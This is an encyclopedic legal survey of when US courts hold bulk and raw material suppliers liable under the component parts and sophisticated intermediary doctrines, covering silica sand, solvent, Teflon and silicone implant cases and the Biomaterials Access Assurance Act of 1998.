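# Liability of bulk and raw material suppliers under the component parts doctrine

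## The basic rules and the chemical and silica sand cases, 1965 to 2004

American product liability law holds sellers responsible for injuries caused by dangerous or defective products, even when the injured person never dealt with the seller. The law is harder to apply to a company that sells sand, solvent or resin in bulk for a buyer to turn into something else than to a factory that makes a ladder someone falls off. Since the 1960s courts have developed several defenses that usually protect bulk suppliers from liability. The best known is the component parts doctrine, under which a supplier of a sound part or material is not liable for a defective finished product unless the supplier substantially took part in integrating the part or material into that product. Most plaintiffs in these suits allege failure to warn, meaning that the company sold its product without adequate warning of a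 risk it knew or should have known about. Much of the law therefore concerns whether a company that sells to a factory must also warn the people who work there or buy what it makes.

### One supply chain, four defenses

A mine may ship silica sand loose, in railcars, to a foundry. The foundry packs the sand into molds, pours in molten metal and breaks the molds away once the casting has hardened. The breaking shatters the grains, and workers nearby breathe in particles too small to see. After years of this, some develop silicosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. Workers' compensation laws generally prevent them from suing the foundry, so they sue the mine.

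The component parts doctrine covers injuries from a finished product, so it is of limited help to the mine when the sand itself injures the foundry worker. It would protect the mine if the mine also sold sand to a glassmaker and a badly designed bottle burst in a customer's hand. The mine would owe no warning about the bottle, because the sand was sound, the mine had no part in the design, and the glassmaker, whose knowledge is what matters here, knew its trade well enough to choose its materials.

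The sophisticated user defense also removes a supplier's duty to warn, but it depends on the worker's own knowledge. A supplier need not warn a person who already knows, or should know, of the danger, because a warning would not have changed what that person did. Few foundry workers know enough about invisible dust for the defense to succeed against them.

The mine has a stronger defense if it can point to the foundry's knowledge of the danger. Under the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, a supplier can meet its duty to warn end users by reasonably relying on an informed buyer to pass the warning on. In *Gray v. Badger Mining Corp*, a Minnesota Supreme Court decision, Hanson (2004) described two situations in which courts have applied the doctrine: the employer already knows as much about the danger as the supplier does, or the supplier gives the employer that knowledge through adequate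 warnings and safety instructions. The bulk supplier doctrine is a specialized version for materials sold in quantity to manufacturers, where the supplier has no practical way to warn the final user because the material is delivered loose. Under both doctrines, courts consider the buyer's knowledge and the supplier's reason for trusting the buyer.

Courts have confused these labels for decades. Marshall (2001), in the Massachusetts decision *Hoffman v. Houghton Chemical Corp*, found "responsible intermediary" used for two different defenses and distinguished them by their effect. Under the bulk supplier doctrine, the supplier has satisfied its duty to warn, whereas under the sophisticated user defense it never had one. Other courts write "no duty" in both situations. A Maryland appeals court objected to this in *Kennedy v. Mobay Corp.* (1990), in a passage that Hanson quotes at length. It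 reasoned that the supplier always has a duty to the people its product endangers, and that the court must decide what conduct satisfies it. The wording affects results, because the supplier's carelessness toward the buyer is irrelevant if it never had a duty. If it had a duty and claims to have met it, a jury can consider what it told the buyer and whether it had cause for doubt.

### Where the rules come from

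Most of this law rests on the Restatement, the American Law Institute's summary of American common law. It binds a court only if that court adopts it. Section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, states the rule for negligent failure to warn. Under this rule, a supplier is liable to expected users only if it (a) knows or has reason to know that the product is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, (b) has no reason to believe that the users will realize the danger, and (c) fails to use reasonable care to inform them.

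Comment n to that section deals with goods that reach the user through someone else. It contains no formula, and courts have mostly worked from the six factors that Kiser (1984), in *Goodbar v. Whitehead Bros*, drew out of it:

- the dangerous condition of the product;
- the purpose for which people use it;
- the form of any warnings given;
- the reliability of the buyer as a conduit for safety information;
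- the magnitude of the risk;
- the burden of requiring the supplier to warn every user directly.

Suppliers often quote the comment's remark that "modern life would be intolerable" if people could not rely on others to do their normal duties, but the same comment also helps plaintiffs. A supplier who knows that the buyer is careless, or that the buyer profits from the users' ignorance, may have to do more than inform the buyer. The required care increases with the danger, and the supplier may have to use a label if the risk is grave and a label is practicable.

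Section 402A of the same Restatement covers strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. It applies to products that reach the user without substantial change, and raw materials often do not meet that condition. Comment p addresses products that a buyer processes further. The Institute took no position on these because it lacked decided cases, but it suggested asking whether responsibility for finding and preventing the danger had shifted to the company making the changes. Its example was pig iron, which has so many uses that its maker is unlikely to be liable for a child's tricycle that a remote buyer makes from it.

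By 1998 courts had decided cases on component suppliers, and the American Law Institute wrote a rule for them in section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Under that rule, a supplier can be liable if the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm, as when a supplier delivers contaminated sand. A supplier can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. A plaintiff relying on this second ground must prove all three elements, so substantial participation alone does not make a supplier liable.

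The section's comment on raw materials uses sand as an example. Such a basic material cannot have a defective design, and the fabricator is responsible if it puts the material to an unsuitable use. A duty to warn would require the supplier to become an expert in many other companies' products. California courts later condensed the rule for such materials into four factors in litigation over silicone implants. Hanson noted that the Institute left open whether a supplier must warn when it understands the risk and knows that its buyer does not.

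### The Lynchburg Foundry and the chemical suppliers

The leading sand case began as three federal suits filed in Virginia in 1982 and 1983. By the time of the ruling, about 132 current and former employees of the Lynchburg Foundry were suing twelve companies that had allegedly sold the foundry silica sand or related products. The employees had worked at its Lower Basin plant, where in the late 1970s about 1,800 people on two or three daily shifts cast engine blocks, transmission housings and smaller parts. Sand arrived loose in railcars and occasionally in trucks, and one employee recalled that it had never come in bags. Conveyors or pneumatic lines carried it to silos.

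The suppliers sought summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a court gives when no material fact is in real dispute. For the motion, they conceded that every plaintiff had worked around every supplier's product, that silica had caused the silicosis, and that the workers had known nothing of the danger. This removed the sophisticated user defense from the case. That left clause (c) of section 388 and the question of whether the suppliers had acted reasonably in leaving the warnings to the foundry.

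There was strong evidence that the foundry knew about the danger of silica dust. One of its vice presidents attended the 1935 meeting of its trade body, the American Foundrymen's Society, which discussed silicosis and dust collection. The foundry's insurer surveyed the plant's dust in 1955. The foundry began using airline respirators at about that time, and later introduced a respirator program and annual chest x-rays. In the early 1960s a local chest physician began monitoring some 180 workers, about 40 of whom already had x-rays suggesting silicosis. A safety director estimated that the foundry spent a million dollars on dust control at Lower Basin between 1974 and 1983. The employee who dealt with the sand suppliers testified that he would have considered warnings from them unnecessary.

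The same record shows that the foundry had not solved its problem. Federal inspectors cited it in 1974 for excess silica dust, and doctors were still diagnosing new cases in 1977. The workers' three experts argued that a company with so much information and such poor results could not count as sophisticated. Kiser called that conclusion "nothing short of amazing", because the experts' own affidavits confirmed that the foundry had the information. The suppliers had never asked what the foundry knew, but the judge held that this did not matter because they could assume that a large company in a knowledgeable industry would meet its legal obligations and protect its financial interests.

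The fourth comment n factor is the buyer's reliability in passing information on. Kiser inferred the foundry's reliability from its knowledge, legal duty and self-interest. That inference assumes a lot, because a company can understand a hazard thoroughly and still tell its workers little. Two former safety officials did testify that the foundry had told workers about the dust and the need for respirators, but Kiser expressly declined to consider how effective those efforts had been.

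The practical objections to direct warnings were stronger. The suppliers would have had to track a large workforce with constant turnover. Workers on the casting floor would never have seen a notice on a railcar, because the sand was unloaded by conveyor and stored in a silo. Only the foundry could train and supervise workers daily, and any safety information from a supplier had to pass through it. Instruction from twelve suppliers, on top of the foundry's own program, would have confused the workers. A sand company also could not make a big customer let it hold classes in the plant, and a witness for one supplier, Manley Brothers, knew of no foundry that would allow it.

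Kiser granted summary judgment on the negligence claims and the remaining warranty claim, reasoning that a buyer who knows of a danger receives no implied promise that the danger is absent. The workers' warranty rights came through the foundry and could be no better than the foundry's. In *Beale v. Hardy*, Chapman (1985) affirmed for the region's federal appeals court and adopted the lower court's opinion.

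Virginia had never accepted section 402A, so the ruling did not settle whether the defense would also defeat a strict liability claim. Smalkin (1987) considered that question in *Higgins v. EI DuPont De Nemours, Inc*. Two Baltimore firefighters had used DuPont's Imron paint on the equipment at their station, and each fathered twins who died at birth. They blamed the deaths on glycol ether acetates, paint ingredients that Eastman and Union Carbide had sold to DuPont in tank cars and tank trucks. The city had handed out the paint in unmarked cans.

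DuPont had known of possible reproductive effects since 1980. Union Carbide sent it a notice in March 1981, Eastman wrote that June, and DuPont's own laboratory later studied the effects. DuPont also made, packaged and labeled the paint, so it could easily warn customers, while the chemical suppliers could not. Smalkin, a federal judge predicting what Maryland's courts would do, granted both suppliers summary judgment. On strict liability, Smalkin reasoned that every failure-to-warn claim, whatever its name, depends on whether the seller acted reasonably. The plaintiffs had cited contrary decisions from New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but these were not binding. The case is a better model for ingredient suppliers than the Lynchburg case because these suppliers had warned their buyer and could prove it.

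Massachusetts adopted the bulk supplier doctrine after a full trial. In March 1989 an explosion at Gotham Ink, a manufacturer in Marlborough, killed two workers and severely injured others. One of the workers had been pumping toluene, a flammable solvent, into a rusty drum on an ungrounded dolly, and a static spark ignited the vapor. The suppliers had sent Gotham safety data sheets about sparks, static and the reuse of empty drums. Gotham held safety meetings, and a bilingual foreman and his son repeated warnings in Portuguese for workers with little English. Gotham was also lax about safety, but no evidence showed that the suppliers knew this. The jury found for the suppliers, and Marshall affirmed the verdict.

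The Massachusetts version is more demanding than the "no duty" language of the two federal rulings. The supplier must plead the doctrine as an affirmative defense, give the buyer adequate warnings, and have reasonable grounds for relying on the buyer. The trial judge had told jurors to consider whether Gotham was in the "best position" to warn its workers. Marshall rejected that test as too uncertain, although the error had only made the defense harder for the suppliers to prove. Juries sometimes find against the supplier under this rule. In *Tilton v. Union Oil Company of California*, Green upheld a verdict for a man whose torch had ignited leftover toluene in a drum. The supplier had won a new trial in an earlier appeal so that jurors could hear the bulk supplier instruction, but it lost again.

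### Sand suppliers after Lynchburg

Courts largely followed the Lynchburg reasoning in foundry cases for two decades. Lockheed Martin sold sand to John Deere's foundry in Dubuque, Iowa, from 1976 to 1983, with a data sheet that, according to WorkCompCentral, described silica as "nontoxic". A worker with silicosis conceded that Deere understood the link between excessive dust and the disease, but argued that Deere did not know of, and had not put in place, the safeguards needed to reach the exposure level that the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) recommended. In *Bergfeld v. Unimin Corp.* (2003), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ruled for the supplier because Deere's general knowledge of the hazard was enough, even with a poor data sheet.

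Badger Mining, a sand supplier, won a similar case in Wisconsin in the same year and lost one in Minnesota the next year. The Wisconsin plaintiff, Laverne Haase, had worked at the Neenah Foundry from 1955 to 1996. According to American Machinist's *Haase v. Badger Mining Corp*, he wore a government-approved respirator for much of his dusty work, but the foundry never gave him the high-efficiency filters that NIOSH recommended in 1992. Two foundry employees testified that they were fully aware of the dangers, kept up with new safety developments and had never relied on Badger when choosing equipment.

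Lawrence Gray, the Minnesota plaintiff, worked at Smith Foundry from 1951 to 1998, apart from two years in the infantry. He too wore the disposable respirators his employer supplied and thought they protected him. Badger's safety director had concluded in the 1980s that disposable masks did not seal well enough for extended use, and the company stopped giving them to its own employees. Yet the data sheet it sent to Smith Foundry from 1992 recommended only "approved dust respirators", a category that included disposable masks. There was also evidence that its shipments before 1981 had carried no warnings.

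Hanson accepted that Badger had probably shown that warning each worker was impractical. But a supplier cannot reasonably rely on a buyer to pass on information the supplier never gave it. There was no evidence that Smith Foundry knew what Badger knew about the masks, and the foundry's safety director testified that he passed new information from data sheets to employees. The court, which considered only negligence, treated these as disputed facts for a jury, so it reversed a ruling for Badger and reinstated the judgment for Gray. The sum was small because the parties had agreed in advance on either $17,500 or $75,000, depending on the appeal.

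The two Badger cases differed in whether the supplier had specific knowledge that the buyer might not have, and whether there was evidence that the buyer used what the supplier sent. The buyer's general awareness of silicosis does not explain the difference, because both foundries had it and both gave workers inadequate respirators. Hanson distinguished the Lynchburg and Dubuque cases on similar grounds, because the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown that suppliers had special knowledge of the failings of disposable masks.

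Badger also raised the component parts doctrine as a defense. Hanson replied that the foundry did not use sand as a component of any finished product, and that the sand, not the casting, endangered the workers. This reply seems right, given that Badger developed sand specifically for foundries and admitted that it understood the process. The California Supreme Court returned to the same problem in 2016, in *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties*.

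### Bags, blasters and the Texas remand

The Texas Supreme Court took a different approach in a case about abrasive blasting, in which workers clean metal with a high-pressure spray of crushed flint, a stone made mostly of silica. Raymond Gomez started this work at 18 and did it for about six and a half years. Humble Sand & Gravel, a family business with eight employees, sold flint in 100-pound bags to Spincote, one of his employers. For most of that time, the bags had a label, copied from a competitor's, warning that the product could injure health without "proper protective equipment". The label did not mention death or the need for an air-fed hood. Gomez read it and asked his foreman, who told him that his hood and mask would be enough. A jury awarded Gomez about $2 million.

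Hecht (2004), in *Humble Sand & Gravel, Inc. v. Gomez*, considered the duty to warn blasting companies separately from the duty to warn their workers. Humble did not have to warn the companies, because the danger of silica dust and the need for air-fed hoods had been common knowledge in their industry for decades. Faults in the documents Humble sent to Spincote therefore did not matter. The workers were generally unaware of the danger, so this reasoning did not settle whether Humble had to warn them.

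Humble argued that suppliers may rely on employers to warn their own workers, because the law requires employers to do so. Kiser had accepted much the same argument twenty years earlier. Hecht found it too broad, since it would excuse suppliers from warning customers' employees of any risk the customers should have known about. The argument was also inconsistent with the evidence. A government-sponsored survey of some 400 businesses in 1974 had found respiratory equipment in blasting "generally deplorable", and blasting companies widely disregarded the federal safety rules.

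The court then weighed the likelihood of serious injury from a missing warning, the burden of giving one, its feasibility and effectiveness, the reliability of employers, the other protections available and the social consequences of imposing a duty. Several of these factors weighed against Humble. A better label would have cost very little, and the employers were unreliable. But the trial record did not show whether most flint came in bags or in bulk, whether blasters ordinarily handled the bags, or whether a stronger label would have changed their behavior. Gomez had testified that it would have changed his, but Hecht held that one worker's experience could not create a duty for a whole industry.

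The court reversed and ordered a new trial. It did not decide whether flint suppliers have a duty to warn blasting workers, but it put the burden on Humble to show that the proposed warnings would have been ineffective in the industry generally. The Texas trial judge would therefore have to consider the trade as a whole, whereas Minnesota's court had examined what one supplier told one foundry.

Justice Harriet O'Neill, joined by one colleague, dissented. She argued that the comment n factors all pointed toward liability and that Humble had given Spincote misleading information, including a recommendation to reuse flint, which makes the dust finer. She also doubted that anyone could conduct the new trial. She asked how many workers would have to ignore a good label before the duty disappeared, and whether "the industry" meant Texas or the whole country. This objection about proof is the dissent's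 best, because the majority's answer, that duty always depends on general consequences, does not tell a trial judge where to set those thresholds. In 2005 the same court sent back another blasting case, *U.S. Silica Co. v. Tompkins*, for the same inquiry. In its opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the court also asked the trial court to consider whether it mattered that Tompkins had started blasting in the late 1960s, years before Gomez.

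## Suppliers of Teflon and silicone for implants, to 2008

The workers in the sand cases sued the mines because workers' compensation laws kept them from suing the foundry. Implant patients could sue the company that made the implant, but it often could not pay them. Mansfield (1995), in *Reflections on Current Limits on Component and Raw Material Supplier Liability*, listed the manufacturer's insolvency and a missed deadline for suing it among the usual reasons for suing a supplier. Bexis, a defense lawyer who blogs about drug and device cases under that pen name, adds another reason, which is that federal law protects the manufacturer from state claims in some cases.

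Vitek, which made jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy after numerous patients sued it, so the patients turned to DuPont, which had sold Vitek its Teflon. Bankruptcy explains less about the suits over breast implants. Dow Corning, a leading maker, entered bankruptcy in 1995, but the women who sued General Electric over its silicone had routinely sued other companies as well.

### DuPont and the Proplast jaw implant

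Charles Homsy, an engineer at DuPont from 1959 to 1966, proposed that the company explore medical uses for Teflon, its brand of chemically inert plastic. The plastics department rejected the idea within days, mainly because it feared liability, but also because it expected little profit. Homsy left for Methodist Hospital in Houston, where he worked on implants and ordered Teflon from DuPont.

DuPont replied in March 1967 that Teflon "is not made for medical use" and that it had not done the long-term studies such use required. Its letter also described published research that suggested a danger, including a 1963 report by the British researcher John Charnley on tissue reactions to particles worn off Teflon. DuPont would fill the order only if the hospital accepted full responsibility, and the hospital agreed in writing. Homsy answered that he already knew the studies. He blamed the reactions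 on the physical form of the particles, not on Teflon itself.

Homsy then invented Proplast, a porous mixture of Teflon with carbon fibers or aluminum oxide that body tissue could grow into, and founded Vitek to sell it. In 1977 DuPont had him sign a statement repeating that it made no medical grades of Teflon. Expert panels of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that long-term trials had shown Proplast to be safe. In 1983 the agency let Vitek market a Proplast implant for the temporomandibular (jaw) joint as substantially equivalent to an older device, without approving the implant itself. Many of the implants broke into fragments that irritated tissue and wore away the surrounding bone. DuPont stopped supplying Vitek in November 1989, and the FDA ordered Proplast implants off the market in January 1991.

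Three women who had received Vitek's implants in 1985 or 1986 sued DuPont in Connecticut. In *Lamontagne v. E.I. Du Pont De Nemours & Company, Inc* (Kearse, 1994), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Connecticut, upheld summary judgment for DuPont. Connecticut law requires a seller to warn only of dangers it knows or should know about, so the women had to show that DuPont knew, or should have known, that the implant was hazardous.

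Their evidence was the 1960s studies and a 1984 memorandum by Michael Bernhardt, a DuPont employee who had attended a conference of oral surgeons. According to Bernhardt's notes, one surgeon pleaded for better materials, another reported that Proplast "deteriorates rapidly", and a third described 173 patients, 93 percent of whom had improved at least somewhat. Kearse gave the old studies little weight because they concerned pure Teflon in hips, which bear far more load than jaws. The memorandum was also insufficient, because it mentioned no discussion of Vitek's new implant and most reports from surgeons with long experience of Proplast were favorable. DuPont had no duty to become an expert in implants or to follow developments in the field.

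The lack of any mention of Vitek's device is a weak reason to discount the memorandum, since the surgeons were describing the same material in the same joint. The mixed results and the FDA's acceptance of Proplast support the ruling better. Kearse's reasoning also did not rule out a claim by a patient who could prove that a supplier knew of the danger.

Bowman (1996), in *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation*, left much less room for supplier liability. When the Eighth Circuit reviewed the roughly 280 consolidated cases, the patients had narrowed their claims to a Teflon film that Vitek laminated onto one side of the implant to protect the Proplast from wear. Bowman held that it was irrelevant whether DuPont could have foreseen the danger. The film worked safely in pipe insulation and solar collectors, so the defect lay in Vitek's decision to use it in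 a jaw implant. Each implant sold for at least $50 and contained a few cents' worth of Teflon. Bowman thought it unfair, and an intolerable burden on business, to make the ingredient's seller pay for the manufacturer's mistake.

Other federal appeals courts had also ruled for DuPont. Higginbotham (1994), in *Klem v. E.I. DuPont De Nemours Co*, noted that DuPont had told Vitek about failed experiments with Teflon implants and that Vitek had accepted full responsibility for its own implants.

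One judge on Bowman's panel, Heaney, dissented in *Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implant Recipients v. E.I. Du Pont De Nemours*. He pointed to evidence that DuPont knew about Vitek's plans and knew that Teflon can disintegrate in load-bearing implants of any design. A chemist with more than thirty years at DuPont had testified that all Teflon fragments severely under constant pressure from sharp edges. Heaney would have let a jury decide what DuPont knew, and whether it should have warned Vitek adequately or refused to sell. The dissent is convincing about DuPont's knowledge but less so about the warning, because Homsy had heard about the wear problem in 1967 and dismissed it. The harder question is whether a supplier must stop selling to an expert buyer who rejects its warning.

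### General Electric's silicone and the four factors

Women with breast implants brought similar claims against the companies that had sold the silicone. Benke (1998), in *Artiglio v. General Electric Co*, considered a California suit by women whose implants came from McGhan Medical. General Electric (GE) had sold McGhan silicone compounds in 55-gallon drums and 5-gallon pails. McGhan could make enough gel for 880 implants by cooking the contents of one drum and one pail together. It made the shells from another pair of compounds. GE mixed its silicone to the implant makers' specifications and promised only that the silicone met them. In its shipping papers, GE told each user to test whether the material suited the intended purpose.

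The women alleged that GE knew, or should have known, that silicone was unsuitable for medical devices and had not told its customers. There was some evidence that GE knew of hazards from airborne silicone particles and from silicone fluids injected into laboratory animals.

An earlier California decision favored the women. In *Putensen v. Clay Adams, Inc.* (1970), a surgeon had stretched and soaked ordinary plastic tubing to make a heart catheter, which kinked inside the patient. The court held that a jury could find the tubing's maker negligent for failing to discover the problem or warn about it. Benke accepted that suppliers sometimes have such a duty. But later cases, including those on Teflon, showed that a supplier is not liable to the final consumer when four factors are present:

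- the material is not inherently dangerous;
- the supplier sells it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer;
- the buyer substantially changes it during manufacture;
- the supplier has a limited role in developing and designing the finished product.

Benke called the first factor perhaps the most important. GE's silicone was not inherently dangerous, because other manufacturers used it safely in many nonmedical products. Its basic ingredient went into bed pads, circuit boards and food additives. Any danger arose only when a company put the silicone in a medical device.

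On the second factor, the implant makers had a legal duty to investigate the hazards of their products and were able to test them, which put them in a much better position than the surgeon with the tubing. GE had also told them in its disclaimers that they were responsible for judging suitability. Benke also found nothing in the record to suggest that GE's extra information would have changed how they used silicone. This reasoning is open to doubt because it depends on predicting how McGhan would have reacted to facts that GE had allegedly withheld.

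The third factor also favored GE, although its silicone came as kits with instructions. McGhan still had to cook the silicone, form the shells, inject the gel and package the implants, which was far more processing than stretching a tube. On the fourth factor, GE had regularly discussed specifications and manufacturing problems with its customers, but it did not control the design, testing or labeling of any implant. Benke relied on a draft comment to section 5 of the Restatement (Third), under which technical advice alone is not substantial participation. The court affirmed summary judgment for GE. The claims of deceit and breach of warranty also failed, because GE showed that it had never told McGhan its silicone was suitable for the body, and the women hardly contested this.

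### Judge Pointer's rulings on foam and silicone

Federal breast implant suits from almost every state went to Sam Pointer, a judge in Alabama, for pretrial rulings. Pointer (1995), in *In Re Silicone Gel Breast Implants Products Liability Litigation*, granted summary judgment to Scotfoam, a maker of polyurethane foam for mattresses, furniture and carpet underlay. Wilshire Foam cut some of this foam into thin sheets, had them specially washed and sold them to several industries as "clean wipes". Implant makers sealed the sheets onto their implants as an outer cover. Less than 0.00001 percent of Scotfoam's production went into implants.

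The plaintiffs alleged that Scotfoam had kept quiet about chemicals that foam may release as it degrades and that studies had linked to cancer in laboratory animals. By 1984, Scotfoam knew that some of its foam was going into implants. Pointer held that this knowledge created no duty to warn patients or their doctors. The foam had hundreds of safe uses, and Scotfoam had no feasible way to reach them. Advertising or letters to surgeons would have been of doubtful value against the implant makers' own marketing.

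Pointer considered separately whether Scotfoam should have warned the companies that bought its foam. He concluded that even if it should have, a warning would not have prevented the injuries, because the implant makers already knew more than Scotfoam did. One of them had sent studies on polyurethane and cancer to the FDA in 1982. His conclusion is therefore better supported than Benke's similar prediction about McGhan.

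The same court at first denied GE summary judgment. Pointer ruled in March 1996 that a jury in at least some states might find GE liable. In a second opinion, *In Re Silicone Gel Breast Implants Products Liability Litigation*, Pointer (1997) reversed that decision and ruled for GE in every breast implant case then before the court or later sent there. Between the two decisions, the American Law Institute had approved its draft of section 5, and Pointer thought the law had become more certain.

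Pointer also changed his mind about whether the implant makers substantially changed GE's silicone. He had earlier seen a real dispute on this point, but now concluded that they clearly did, because they mixed it with solvent, dipped molds into it, baked the shells, filled them with gel and sterilized the result. The silicone also had more than one use. GE had developed several of the compounds at the request of implant makers, but had also sold them to companies such as Goodyear and IBM, which used them safely in other products.

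Pointer had the most difficulty with GE's role in design. GE had tailored some compounds to the needs of Medical Engineering Corporation (MEC), recommended mixing ratios and helped another maker, Heyer-Schulte, eliminate ripples in its shells. Pointer compared this help to an example in the draft Restatement, in which a chemical company recommends a resin to a maker of water heaters and advises on processing. The heater company then designs walls that are too thin, and one fails. The resin seller is not liable in that example, and Pointer held that GE's help was similar.

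### Dow Corning as a supplier to its rivals

Dow Corning made its own breast implants and sold silicone to competing manufacturers. Heyer-Schulte and MEC bought ingredients from it and, starting in 1976, two-part kits for making gel. A woman could therefore have Dow Corning's gel inside an implant carrying another company's name.

Dow Corning's bankruptcy plan, which took effect in June 2004, put women with such claims in Class 7. They could settle with a trust or pursue their claims against the DCC Litigation Facility, a company that handled the claims in Dow Corning's place. In *In re Dow Corning Corporation*, Hood (2008) ruled on the claims of ten women in Class 7 who had turned down the settlement. The Litigation Facility sought summary judgment, arguing that Dow Corning was a bulk supplier like GE. Hood applied Pointer's four factors and found a factual dispute on each of them for the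 gel.

Dow Corning recommended that buyers of its gel kits mix three parts of one liquid with one part of the other and cook the mixture at 320°F for three hours and twenty minutes, the same recipe it used in its own implants. Heyer-Schulte and MEC generally followed the recipe and added nothing, so a jury could find that they had not substantially changed the gel and that Dow Corning had taken a substantial part in making it.

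Dow Corning had also made promises that GE never made. In its brochure, the company presented itself as the leading authority on medical silicone and told buyers they could cut back on testing because "We've already done it for you." Yet in 1983 one of its scientists wrote that nobody had tested this gel for long-term safety, and worried that the company was misleading its customers. Internal studies suggested that silicone fluids could affect the immune system. In a long-term study, researchers followed 42 women with implants, and nine developed pain or inflammation. Dow Corning did not share these results with Heyer-Schulte or MEC. Both buyers knew the implant business well, but there was evidence that they had relied on Dow Corning for the safety of the gel.

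The Litigation Facility responded by citing later scientific reviews. In 1998 a court-ordered panel had found no association between silicone implants and connective tissue disease, and in 1999 the Institute of Medicine had found no convincing evidence of clinically significant immune effects. Hood held that Dow Corning's own results still left a question for trial. The reviews could have been a strong defense at trial, because they address whether the silicone made anyone ill. But Hood was deciding only whether the supplier defense defeated the claims before trial, and expressly did not rule on their merits.

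Eight of the ten women also said that their implants had ruptured. Hood dismissed the rupture claims because Heyer-Schulte and MEC had designed and made the shells themselves, but did not dismiss the claims that Dow Corning had failed to warn about the gel.

Plaintiffs who sued Dow Chemical, one of Dow Corning's two parent companies, mainly alleged that it had carelessly researched silicone on Dow Corning's behalf, not that it had sold a raw material. Bowman noted in a later opinion that Dow Chemical had "enjoyed consistent success" in the jaw implant suits.

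### The cost of a warning for every use

Mansfield, who had represented DuPont in the jaw implant cases, made an economic argument for protecting suppliers. A material such as Teflon has so many uses that collecting and passing on safety information about each could cost a great deal compared with making the material. Requiring suppliers to do this before they could sell the material might price it out of the market. The maker of the finished product has to study only its own use. Mansfield concluded that a supplier should be liable for a missing warning only when the danger accompanies most or all uses of the material, as with raw asbestos.

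This argument is strongest for a supplier that would have to research the danger. A supplier that already knows about one dangerous use doesn't have to pay for research and can write to the buyer at little cost. Mansfield would generally protect that supplier too. One of his main examples is *Crossfield v. Quality Control Equipment Co.* (1993), in which a worker caught her hand in the chain of a machine for cleaning chitterlings. The company that sold the chain knew of the hazard and had redesigned the machine to remove it, but the court ruled in the company's favor. Mansfield acknowledged in a footnote that courts had suggested exceptions for a supplier that knows its buyer is breaking the law, or that conceals conclusive knowledge that its material is unsuitable.

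A better reason to hesitate over a knowledge exception is that it could force suppliers to follow up whatever any employee happens to hear. The patients, for example, used Bernhardt's conference notes against DuPont. But courts could avoid most of that burden by limiting the exception to clear, actual knowledge and requiring suppliers to warn only the direct buyer. DuPont's 1967 letter would largely satisfy such a rule. On the evidence before Hood, Dow Corning would have broken it.

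Fischer (2002), in *Product Liability*, examined why courts seem to contradict each other about when suppliers are liable. The maker of Teflon did not have to warn about medical implants, nor did the seller of a chain used in a chitterling machine have to give a warning. But the maker of a general-purpose electrical switch could be liable for not warning one buyer that metallic dust might make the button stick, and the maker of a diesel engine could be liable for not telling the buyer that a gasoline truck needed a special shutoff valve.

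Fischer wanted courts to exempt suppliers unless their part or material is clearly defective, and to make exceptions only when efficiency and fairness both favor liability. Efficiency means placing responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the company that can find or prevent the danger at the lowest cost. For medical uses of Teflon, that was the device maker. DuPont sold so little Teflon for this purpose that research would probably have cost far more than the sales brought in. Liability would have encouraged it to refuse all medical buyers, including those with valuable uses.

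The same reasoning favors liability when the supplier already knows of the danger. Fischer noted that courts hold a company liable if it builds a part to a buyer's design knowing that the design is excessively dangerous. Such a company is more likely to be the cheapest cost avoider because it doesn't need to investigate the danger. This supports Heaney's dissent more than Mansfield's rule, although Fischer approved of the Teflon decisions.

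The cheapest cost avoider can be hard to identify, and sometimes two companies have to act. Fischer quoted an example from an earlier writer, Richard Cunningham, in which one company can detect a danger and warn about it for $23, a second can fix it for $25, and the expected liability is $35. Each company would rather do its part than pay $35, so together they spend $48 to avoid a $35 loss.

Fischer therefore preferred a more practical test from *Verge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1978). Ford had sold a truck chassis that another company turned into a garbage truck. The truck, which had no backup alarm, backed into a man. The court asked who customarily installs backup alarms, who has the relevant expertise, and at what stage installation is most feasible. It ruled for Ford because the chassis had many uses and not all of them required an alarm.

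Fischer thought these three questions more useful than the Restatement's test of substantial participation. For example, a company may help design a conveyor but be unable to supply a safety shield that a contractor must build on site. The question of expertise also helps to explain the silicone rulings. GE and Dow Corning both advised implant makers on mixing, but only Dow Corning made implants itself and told its buyers that it had already done their testing.

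## The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998

DuPont won nearly all of its jaw implant cases, but it spent far more defending them than it had earned from the Teflon. The House Judiciary Committee (1998) used the company as an example in *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, its report on the bill that became the Act. In ten years, patients had sued DuPont 651 times in 41 states over less than $100 worth of Teflon, and the company had spent several million dollars defending itself. The committee took these figures from a July 1997 letter from a DuPont lawyer to Senator Joseph Lieberman, one of the bill's authors.

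The figures are therefore DuPont's own, and other accounts of the cost vary widely. In *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1997*, the House Judiciary Committee's (1997) record of a June 1997 hearing, jaw implant patient Donald Doty put the cost at $8 million. A White House background paper from August 1998 repeated a supplier's claim of $40 million in court costs over a nickel's worth of Teflon. The $100 figure also calls for caution. At a nickel each, 651 implants would contain about $33 worth of Teflon, and the 25,000 or so implants that Doty mentioned would contain about $1,250 worth. DuPont's lawyer was probably counting only the implants in the lawsuits. Even if DuPont's sales were $1,250, its legal bills were more than a thousand times that amount.

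DuPont lost at least once at trial. An Oregon court awarded $468,000 to a patient, Judy Hoyt, according to *DuPont*, an item in the medical device newsletter The Gray Sheet. DuPont planned to appeal, and had already won dismissal of 71 other cases. Lieberman (1998), in *Product Liability Reform Act*, told the Senate that no biomaterials supplier had ultimately lost such a case, which implies that Hoyt's award did not stand.

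### Suppliers leave the implant market

Some suppliers concluded that the medical market was not worth the risk. DuPont stopped selling polyester yarn to device makers in 1994. Stephen Kaiser, whose artificial heart valve had a ring made of that material, told the House subcommittee that its implant market was worth less than $200,000, compared with $9 billion for its other industrial uses. Industry representatives put 1992 worldwide revenue from all medical uses of polyacetal, a resin used in heart valves, at $214.50. Another witness counted at least 14 suppliers that had left the market. Lieberman cited an Aronoff Associates study in which 75 percent of the suppliers surveyed were unwilling to sell to implant makers under existing conditions.

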